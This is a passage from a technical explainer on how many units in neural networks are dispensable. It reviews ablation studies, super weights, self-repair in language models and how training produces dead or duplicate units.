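where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to a single class, and 0 means that it doesn't distinguish between classes. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095 in the digit classifier, which is close to nothing, and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. Pooling the layers may have added to it, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage from removal fell.

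In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting feature maps to zero did less damage than setting them to their means. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 small. One possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that a ReLU map is often at or near zero, so its mean is a value that the later layers seldom receive.

These experiments all measured the network's overall performance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also measured accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the later ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In three convolutional layers of the Places version of AlexNet, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. By this measure, every unit in those layers is dormant. But for more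 than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest loss was 50 points.

One of these units responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

The largest drop among 365 classes can look big by chance alone, so these drops should be compared with what chance would produce. If removing a unit changed whether a random 10% of images were classified correctly, as often for the better as for the worse, the worst-affected class in Places, which has 200 test images per class, would lose about 7 points. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, it would lose about 14. Drops of more than 10 points are therefore hard to explain by chance in Places, but would be weak evidence in ImageNet.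 Zhou and colleagues also deleted random mixtures of units, instead of single units, as a control. The largest class losses were smaller, which supports the view that individual units specialise.

They then removed several units together, at each step choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect.

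Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested which kinds of unit matter most to a network's output. They divided each layer of four ImageNet classifiers into sixteen equal groups, according to how strongly the units preferred a given class and how active they were in general. Then they ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, most of the other groups had little effect when removed.

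The damage also depended heavily on the class. Removing one sixteenth of AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, whereas for "junco", a small bird, no group in any layer produced a fall of more than 60. Some groups responded strongly to everything except a given class. A classifier trained on their activations could recognise that class well, but removing them did not affect the network's ability to identify it. The network may have ignored these units, or it may have had the same information from elsewhere.

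Removing units at random has a milder effect. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three copies of a small convolutional network on digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They removed 10% to 50% of the units in a single layer, and accuracy changed only marginally for the smaller amounts.

### Random subsets with a new output layer

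The highest percentages come from experiments that allow some repair after units are removed. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took image networks already trained on ImageNet and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output. They kept a random subset of that layer's units and trained a new output layer on it for a new task. The redundancy is 1 − f/n, where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of random units that keeps at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. They averaged over five random draws for each subset size.

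| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

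The percentages are coarse because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes. On CIFAR-10, the layers range from 384 to 4,096 units, but every network needed about 100 to 205 of them. Much of the difference between 70% and 95% therefore reflects the width of the layer. This pattern doesn't hold on the flowers dataset, where ResNet18 needed 256 units and ResNet50 needed more than 1,600.

Nanda and colleagues found less redundancy in versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. When the final layer had eight units, the new classifier needed nearly all of them.

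A random subset works because the units' activations overlap so much. Nanda and colleagues compared k random units with the first k principal components, the k weighted sums of units that retain the most variation. Once k exceeded about a fifth of the units in the ResNet50 layer, the random units did about as well as the principal components. This suggests that many units are approximately linearly dependent.

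Units that count as spare in this test are not necessarily dormant. The new output layer has new write weights, so either unit in Casper and colleagues' balanced pair would count as spare, though neither is dormant. Deleting 90% of ResNet50's last layer, the figure in the table, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged might give a much worse result.

### Dead units in OPT and spare numbers in BERT

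Voita and colleagues counted dead units in OPT, a family of language models from Meta with ReLU units and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens (words and pieces of words) through the models, from sources that included encyclopedia articles, computer code, court opinions and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units never activated.

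All the dead units were in the first half of the network. Larger models tended to have more of them, but the model with 350 million parameters had none. Unlike the others, that model applies a normalising step after each block instead of before.

Deleting all of these dead units together would leave the model's outputs on those 20 million tokens exactly the same. The count does not include dormant units that are active, and the second half of an OPT model may contain many of them.

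The dead units may respond to other text. If a unit responds to one token in N, the chance of missing it in T independently drawn tokens is about e^(−T/N). For T = 20 million, that chance is 14% for a unit that responds to one token in ten million and 82% for a unit that responds to one in a hundred million. Misses are more likely in real text, because rare words come in clusters.

OPT models contain such specialised units. In the largest model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 units that each respond almost exclusively to a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather" or "school". They also found ten units in the second layer of the smallest model that respond to position in the text, regardless of the words. Each unit covers its own ranges of positions, and together the ten cover every position, so Voita and colleagues judged that none is redundant. They based this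 on when the units activate and did not test it by ablating them.

Another frequently quoted figure, that 85% of the neurons in BERT are redundant, comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses "neuron" in a different sense, to mean one number in the running vector that the model keeps for each word, counted separately after every layer. BERT has 768 such numbers at each of 13 points, or 9,984 in all.

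Researchers grouped units whose activations rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens of text, kept one random unit from each group, and trained new classifiers on the remaining units. The tasks included labelling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers using about 1,500 units were as accurate on average as those using all 9,984. In XLNet, a similar model, the researchers could discard 92% of the units.

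At the setting behind these figures, two numbers could share a group with a correlation of about 0.3, meaning either one accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The discarded numbers were therefore not copies of the ones that stayed. Dalvi and colleagues established that 15% of the numbers hold enough information for those tasks. They withheld the other 85% only from the new classifiers and ran BERT itself intact, so the experiment does not show how BERT would perform without them.

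### Counting inactive units in gated models

In the gated units of most current language models, the number of inactive units depends on how small an activation the experimenter counts as inactive. A common choice for the gate function is g(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)). If the gate's sum, a · x, is −4 and the other sum, u · x, is 3, then g(a · x) is about −0.072 and the activation, z = g(a · x)(u · x), is about −0.22. This unit is inactive if the limit on the activation's size is 0.3, but active if the limit is 0.1.

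No limit on z alone can be right, because the size of z is partly arbitrary. If we divide all the weights in u by 10 and multiply the write weights by 10, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the activation becomes −0.022, so the unit now counts as inactive under the limit of 0.1 too. In a ReLU network, this rescaling can't turn a dead unit into a live one or the reverse, because an activation of zero stays zero when rescaled.

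A better criterion for gated models is the size of a unit's whole contribution, z_j w_j, relative to the layer's output. Rescaling does not affect this ratio. It can still mislead, because later layers may discard a large contribution or amplify a small one. It is safest to drop the term "dead" and count dormant units by ablation, with a stated limit on KL divergence. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft reported that they could silence 128 last-layer units together, in two models, with a mean divergence below 0.001. Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 units in each layer, so 128 would be less than 1% of one layer. The result gives only a lower bound on how many units can be removed.

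### Weights that a model cannot lose

At the other extreme, some language models depend on a few individual weights. Yu and colleagues identified these "super weights" in 2025. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting the weights at the published positions to zero and measuring perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. This is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better.

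In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663, which corresponds to an increase of 8.2 in the average loss. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, fell from about 61% to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Perplexity also rose sharply in OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the four other models for which the published positions were used.

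Each published super weight is one of the write weights of a single unit in a feed-forward block. Ablating that unit would remove the super weight's contribution along with the rest of the unit's output, so it would very probably ruin the model too. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only the weights, not whole units.

These weights are not tied to rare inputs. Across 1,000 samples of text, the same nine positions in OLMo-1B always produced the largest activation spikes. Removing the right weights would therefore reveal their importance on a test set of ordinary text, but removing units at random might miss them. If a model had nine indispensable units, a random 1% of its units would include none of them 91% of the time, while a random half would almost always include at least one.

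It is not yet clear how common super weights are. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five more models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and saw no measurable effect. They concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. However, they chose the largest weights because they had no published super weight positions for these models. A super weight is distinguished by the activation it causes and need not be among the largest weights, so these models may have super weights in positions that nobody has tested.

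### The measurements side by side

The table gives each result with the test that produced it. The networks in all rows except the last are no longer current.

| Source | Year | Network | What the experimenters did | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | 2018 | Classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Zeroed growing random sets of units | Accuracy at each step | A curve, with no single fraction |
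| Zhou and colleagues | 2018 | AlexNet on Places, three layers | Zeroed one unit at a time | Overall accuracy falls by less than 1 point | All units qualify singly |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2018 | AlexNet on Places, last convolutional layer | Zeroed one unit at a time | No class loses more than 10 points | Fewer than half qualify |
| Meyes and colleagues | 2019 | MNIST classifier, first layer of 20 units | Zeroed one unit at a time | Accuracy falls by roughly 1.4 points | 4 of 20 qualify |
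| Meyes and colleagues | 2020 | Three small image classifiers | Zeroed random 10–50% of a layer | Change in accuracy | Marginal for the smaller amounts |
| Dalvi and colleagues | 2020 | BERT and XLNet | Withheld numbers from newly trained classifiers | No loss of average accuracy | 85% and 92% |
| Hayne and colleagues | 2022 | Four ImageNet classifiers | Zeroed one sixteenth of a layer at a time | Fall in the rank of the correct class | One group does most of the damage in two of them |
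| Nanda and colleagues | 2023 | Six image networks, last layer before the output | Dropped random units and trained a new output layer | At least 90% of the full accuracy | 20% to 95% |
| Voita and colleagues | 2023 | OPT, up to 66 billion parameters | Counted activations on over 20 million tokens | Activation is always zero | Over 70% in some early layers, none in the second half |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 2026 | OLMo-1B | Zeroed known super weights | Perplexity | 3,663 times higher |

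### Why there is no single fraction

The share of units that are dispensable depends on the criterion as well as the layer. The two rows for AlexNet concern the same network and the same way of removing units, but in the last convolutional layer, all units are dispensable when the criterion is overall accuracy, and fewer than half are when it is the worst-affected class.

The number of units that count as removable also depends on the threshold. A requirement to keep 90% of the original accuracy allows a classifier that was right 95% of the time to fall to 85.5%, which nearly triples its errors. In the small digit network of Meyes and colleagues, a limit of 1 percentage point would rule out even the unit whose removal changed accuracy by 1.4 points, while a limit of 12 points would admit a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and on which recognition of the digit 1 depended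 heavily.

Severe damage to a model can look moderate on some measures. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, so the model could no longer usefully predict text. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model's answer on that test is whichever of four given options it gives the highest probability, and the options can keep their order even when all four have become extremely improbable.

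Even more units can be removed if the network is retrained afterward. In 2019, Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the feature maps in either of two important layers of VGG-19, a larger ImageNet classifier. One pass through the training data brought top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the network's top five answers) back to within a percentage point of the original. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of a layer's maps were gone, and accuracy was still less than 4 points below the original. This result is useful for making networks smaller, but it doesn't show that the removed maps were idle.

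In the same network, the effect of removing maps depends heavily on the layer. Removing 10% of the maps did far more harm in those two layers than elsewhere. Raising the share removed from 10% to 25% made almost no difference in a layer between those two, but it made the damage much worse in three earlier layers. An average over all of VGG-19 would describe none of these layers well. An average over OPT would not describe its layers well either, because its dead units are all in the first half.

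Finally, the number of units that can be removed without effect depends on what the network has to recognise. In the 2020 experiments of Meyes and colleagues, randomly removing half the first layer of the network for Japanese characters lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and by 0.4 on another. A test on only the second class would have suggested that half the layer was unnecessary.

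## When other units make up for the one removed

Deleting either unit B or unit C alone from the four-unit network changes no answers, but deleting both changes one in four answers. A small effect from removing one unit therefore does not show that the unit does little.

Neither unit's output changes when the other is removed. When x2 is 1, removing either unit raises y by 1 and removing both raises it by 2, so the effects on y add up. The average KL divergence, however, rises from 0.04 for either removal alone to 0.16 for both, about twice the sum. The excess comes from the scoring, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, and an answer changes only when y crosses the threshold. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects therefore does not prove that one unit took over the work of another.

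The same caution applies to the small digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues. They removed pairs of units to check whether different parts of the network held the same knowledge about a class, and found that removing a pair reduced performance more than the two separate removals added together. Overlap between the units would explain this, but so would the classification threshold. If the network classifies an image by a comfortable margin, it can still classify it correctly after losing either unit but not after losing both, even if the two units respond to quite different features.

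Some units also work against a correct answer. In the same network, removing one of the most important units raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, even though overall accuracy fell. This kind of opposition matters a great deal in language models.

A computer can quickly test all 190 pairs of units in the first hidden layer of the digit classifier, but Llama-3-8B has about 100 billion pairs. Researchers who study compensation in language models have therefore mostly removed one component and looked for changes in the others.

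### The Hydra effect

After its last layer, a transformer normalises the running vector, dividing it by a measure of its length, and then calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the vector is the sum of what the layers have added, a researcher can work out how much a component's own output adds to a given token's score, which is called the component's direct effect. Ablating the component measures its total effect, which also includes any resulting changes in later layers.

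McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The total effect ought to be at least as large, since removing a component should also harm later layers that use its output. The prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and recalculated the direct effect of every layer.

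In examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating an attention layer brought its direct effect to about zero on average. When they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the score of the leading token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they point out that the compensation is only partial.

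The later feed-forward layers also changed. They lowered the leading token's score in the intact model, but lowered it less after the ablation. This change and layer 20's increased support for the token each make up for part of the loss.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop spares. Dropout therefore can't explain why layer 20 compensates for the loss of layer 18. It is also unclear whether layer 20 restores only the effect on the final scores or also supplies information that other layers would have taken from layer 18.

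### Repair by rescaling and by reduced opposition

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on a smaller scale and on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

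Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so something has made up for three fifths of the head's contribution.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens, it more than made up for the removed head, so the model predicted the correct token better without it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", fits the data.

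Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In that model, no attention head or feed-forward unit comes after them, which leaves only the final normalisation. If S is the number by which the model divides the running vector before the ablation and S′ the number afterwards, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, because the head's output usually points in a similar direction to the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges what remains. If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half the drop of 0.5 that would occur without the change in scale.

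In one head of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of the tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects. The share was 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

However, rescaling cannot replace lost information. It multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If only the removed head favored "John" over "Mary", enlarging the rest of the vector will not restore that preference. Rescaling still looks like repair when the measure is based on the score of one token.

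In the other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe, some units in the feed-forward layers cancel part of what earlier components added to the running vector. When an earlier component is removed, these units have less to cancel, so the score falls by less than expected. Only a few units do this on any one prompt, and they differ between prompts.

### Whether anything is recruited

A unit can appear to compensate without doing anything new. Suppose an early unit adds 1.0 to a score, and a later unit reads the early unit's activation and contributes −0.4 times that amount, so together they add 0.6. Ablating the early unit removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.6, although the unit's direct effect was 1.0. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, self-repair is 0.4, even though the later unit multiplied its input by −0.4 both before and after the ablation.

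Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this, and that no component switches on to fill a gap. They call a later component with a negative multiplier a counterweight, and one with a positive multiplier, which passes the signal on, a relay. Ablation at a single value gives only two points, the intact model and the damaged one, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight that was already active from a backup that switches on. They therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps.

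Their task was to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so one of the two was true and the other false. Let a(x) be an early unit's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m as the midpoint between the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), the dose of a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement the model read, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value.

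Every replacement value falls somewhere on this axis. Zero and the mean fall at different points, and both points change from one pair of statements to the next. The table shows two invented pairs for a unit whose mean over the whole dataset is 2.3.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the true statement | 3 | 2.1 |
| Activation on the false statement | 1 | 1.9 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 2 |
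| Dose for the true statement under zero ablation | −2 | −20 |
| Dose for the true statement under mean ablation | 0.3 | 3 |

In the first pair, zero ablation not only deletes the signal but pushes the activation past the value for the opposite statement, an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Mean ablation is close to neutral in that pair, but in the second it amplifies the original signal threefold. When the contrast between two statements is small, an ordinary replacement value causes a very large change relative to that contrast.

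Ahmad and colleagues used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each, they found one or two "core" units that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these units to a series of doses and measured how much individual later directions contributed to the correct verdict. A direction here is a single unit or another fixed pattern of output, such as one output channel of an attention head. To measure a contribution, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell.

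Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant for the direction and the type of statement (true or false), and γ is the strength of the coupling to the core. A backup that switches on would instead give a flat line with a rise at some point. Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. There were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 in the intact model, so it was opposing the correct verdict. Its contribution rose to +3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed.

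Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. This is good evidence for a smooth response between −1 and 1, though they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. Below −1, the response levels off.

A component's contribution can follow a straight line even if the component did nothing before the ablation. Take the backup unit Q = ReLU(x1 − P) from the earlier example. P equals x1, which is 1 on one input and 0 on its partner, so at dose λ the value of P on the first input is ½ + λ/2. Q is then ½ − λ/2 on that input and 0 on the partner. Its contribution is a straight line with a slope of −½, so Q counts as a counterweight. But at a dose of 1, which is the intact network, its contribution is zero. Most people would call Q a backup, because it opposes nothing until P is disturbed.

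The claim that nothing is recruited therefore requires both the line and a negative contribution in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues present one counterweight in detail for each model, and each meets both conditions. Some other directions they examined had no clear effect in the intact model.

The evidence also comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their write weights, which raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. A second test used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect followed a straight line. All seven were counterweights, including heads that earlier researchers had described as backups.

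Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, while Rushing and Nanda found that it could explain 30%. The two figures are compatible because replacing a head's output with unrelated material tends to shorten the running vector, while giving a unit its value from a nearly identical statement does not necessarily do so.

On either account, single ablations understate what a component does. If a counterweight completely cancelled an early unit's contribution, ablating the unit would leave the output unchanged. The unit would count as dormant, and an engineer could safely delete it. But ablating only the counterweight would change the output, because the early unit's contribution would no longer be cancelled.

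### Removing a direction instead of a unit

Several units can also add the same information to the running vector. An experimenter who does not know which units these are can still remove what they have in common. If o is the output of a layer and d is a vector of length 1, replacing o with

o − (o · d)d

removes everything that lies along d, whichever units put it there. Suppose two active units add (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) to the vector. Ablating one of them halves the first number, which may be too small a change to affect later layers. Removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first number to zero.

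In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared the two methods in a small language model with 125 million parameters. One unit in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it changed the loss by less than 0.001, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For another unit, which responded to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

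These ratios do not show how large the losses were. Removing any direction along which the layer's output varies strongly would do much more damage than removing a random one, because the output has 768 dimensions and a random direction captures very little of it on average. Where the damage occurred is better evidence that the directions have the suggested meaning. Removing the sentence-boundary direction did 4.2 times as much harm at the relevant positions as elsewhere, but removing the function-word direction did only 1.6 times as much.

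The model is also unusual in that Oskin gave a quarter of each feed-forward layer to units that multiply two values between 0 and 1, so that each unit computes something like "A and B" or "A and not B". Ablating these units in all twelve layers at once raised the loss by 5.16, whereas the increases from ablating them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5. Perplexity therefore rose by a factor of about 174, instead of the 33 that the summed increases would give. Ablating the units in the first layer alone raised the loss by 2.23, so most of the importance that single-layer ablation missed lay in later layers, where the units looked nearly removable one layer at a time.

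### Small sets that a model cannot lose

The largest reported gap between single and joint ablation comes from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added random noise to a model's input and ranked its "neurons" by how much their activations changed. They then set the neurons to zero cumulatively, from the highest-ranked down, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Across 21 language models, this took 3 to 45 neurons.

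Masking three neurons in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further was enough to make the model answer simple questions with rows of backslashes. When asked for the capital of France, for example, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron masked and 0.46 with two. With all three masked, the probability was 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

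In two smaller models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four neurons they had found. The table gives the perplexity on ordinary text.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the smaller model, removing the four neurons one at a time raises the loss by a total of 0.09, while removing them together raises it by 11.4. A threshold in the scoring could not plausibly produce a gap that wide. Any one of the four neurons is enough to prevent a collapse, so this is a clear case of overdetermination. It differs from the published super weights, where removing very few weights, each tied to a single unit, ruins a model.

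Removing neurons at random is even less likely to reveal such a set than to hit a super weight, because the sample has to include all four neurons. A random tenth of a model's neurons includes all four about once in 10,000 trials.

Partial masking gave a result unlike the straight lines of Ahmad and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B has seven critical neurons by this method. Halving their activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their sign at full strength raised it only to 26. The size of these activations therefore seems to matter more than their sign, with perplexity rising sharply once they fall below some minimum size. If the activations hardly vary between inputs, replacing them with a constant might do little harm, and zero ablation would then greatly overstate how much information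 they carry.

Qin and colleagues describe masking 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, but that neuron count is harder to accept. The model has 80 layers with 29,568 feed-forward units each, or about 2.4 million in total. Counting every output of every weight matrix in its attention and feed-forward layers gives fewer than 7 million, and counting weights gives 72 billion.

Qin and colleagues do not explain their figure, but the fractions they report imply the totals they used. Three neurons at 0.26 per 100 million imply a total of 1.15 billion, and five at 2.21 per 100 million imply 226 million for Llama-3-8B. Both totals are nearly 500 times the usual number of units. The method may count the same positions many times, for instance on different tokens, but the paper does not confirm this. By the usual count, three neurons are still only about one in 800,000.

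These neurons also may not be single units. Most of them belong to the matrix of write weights, which takes the units' activations as input and produces the layer's output. Every unit contributes to each element of that output. Qin and colleagues do not specify whether they set activations or output elements to zero. Masking neurons in the two matrices of read weights did far less damage. Those experiments did ablate units, because setting either of a gated unit's two sums to zero makes its activation zero. This difference in damage suggests that the critical neurons are elements of the output, although a different ranking of the same units could also explain it.

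Their summary also combines results from two models. The rise in perplexity "by up to 20 orders of magnitude" occurred in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-72B, masking three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000, a little over three orders of magnitude.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found a similar collapse in models that describe images. They masked neurons in the gate matrix, one of the two matrices of read weights, so their result does seem to concern single units. Masking five neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7b collapse for all ten types of object they tested. Its perplexity rose from between 2 and 3.3 to more than 7,000, and it produced no text. In InstructBLIP, another model with about 7 billion parameters, the same collapse took masking between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in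 the picture.

This difference does not show that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust than LLaVA. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size, but for InstructBLIP they also considered how strongly the loss depended on each activation. They then masked neurons from the top of the list down, in steps of 100 for InstructBLIP, so the thousands they needed may include many that contributed nothing to the collapse. The number is an upper limit on the size of the smallest critical set, and a better ranking might find a much smaller one.

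## How training produces redundant units

At each training step, every weight changes in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The usual loss depends only on the network's answers, so a unit that contributes nothing doesn't increase the loss. Much of the redundancy in trained networks comes from units whose gradients are all zero, or from pairs of units with the same gradients.

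### Units that stop learning

For one training example, let s be the sum inside a ReLU unit, z = ReLU(s) its activation and w its write weight. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output that the unit feeds. The chain rule then gives

slope for read weight i = δ × w × ReLU′(s) × xᵢ

slope for the write weight = δ × z

where ReLU′(s) is 1 if s is positive and 0 if it is negative. If s is negative on every training example, both slopes are always zero and the loss no longer changes any of the unit's weights. The unit cannot recover while its inputs stay the same. In the first layer the inputs are the training data, which don't change. In later layers they are the activations of other units, which keep shifting during training and can make s positive again.

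Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still acts on a dead unit. If each step multiplies a weight by 0.999, less than 1% of it is left after 5,000 steps. The write weight of unit D in the four-unit network would fall from 5 to about 0.03. A dead unit that still has large weights late in such training therefore needs some explanation, which matters when inspectors search weights for tampering. The factor depends on the learning rate and the strength of the decay, and at 0.9999 the same shrinkage takes ten times as long.

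Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that decay shrinks a dead first-layer unit without changing the direction of its read weights, so the unit stays dead. Their proof assumes that the bias shrinks too. If the bias is exempt, the unit can become active again. For example, a unit with a read weight of −3, a bias of 1 and an input that is always at least 1 starts with a sum of at most −2. After about 1,100 steps of decay by a factor of 0.999 per step, the read weight is less than 1 in size, and the sum becomes positive for the smallest inputs.

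Units that die during training mostly do so early. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, trained ResNet-18, which has 3,904 feature maps in its convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. The number of dead maps rose sharply near the start, fluctuated a little and then levelled off. Of the maps that were dead at some point, over 99% were dead at the end under Adam, a widely used training method, and about 75% under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, an older method. Under SGD, most revivals came when the learning rate dropped, and most revived maps soon died again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also describes inactive ReLU units as common but notes that few stay inactive for the whole of training.

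Their explanation is that a live unit's weights move about at random because each training step uses only a few examples, whereas a dead unit's weights receive no such noise. A unit can therefore wander across the boundary into inactivity but has nothing to carry it back. In their simplest model, a weight starts at w₀, takes random steps and stops for good if it reaches zero. The probability that it is still alive at time t is

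erf(w₀ / √(2ηt)),

where η is the learning rate and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. For w₀ = 1, this gives 68% when ηt is 1, 25% when it is 10 and 8% when it is 100. The model implies that every unit dies eventually. Real networks stop short of that, probably because the gradients of all units shrink as the network comes to fit its training data.

An experiment on a small digit classifier supports the explanation. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues updated the weights using only the random part of each gradient, and about as many units died as in ordinary training. When they used random noise that also moved the weights of dead units, far fewer units died. In ResNet-18, higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make training noisier, increased the number of units that died.

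Stronger weight penalties also produced more dead units. In ResNet-18, a normalising step rescales the sums inside each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. If the largest rescaled sum is 4, the scale is 0.05 and the offset is −0.3, the unit's largest sum is −0.1, so the unit is dead. Penalising the scale makes this more likely because it pushes the scale towards zero.

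The gradient argument is weaker for the gated units of current language models. When the gate's input s is −10, the slope of the common gate function is about −0.0004, so the weights of an almost inactive unit still change, though very slowly. A gated unit cannot train at all if its write weights and one of its two sets of read weights, u, are all zero, because the gradient for each of its weights then contains a factor of zero.

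### Units that become alike

Suppose two units in a layer have the same read weights, bias and write weights. They then have the same s and z on every example, so every term in the two slope formulas is the same for both units. Each step changes both units by the same amount, and they stay identical for the rest of training.

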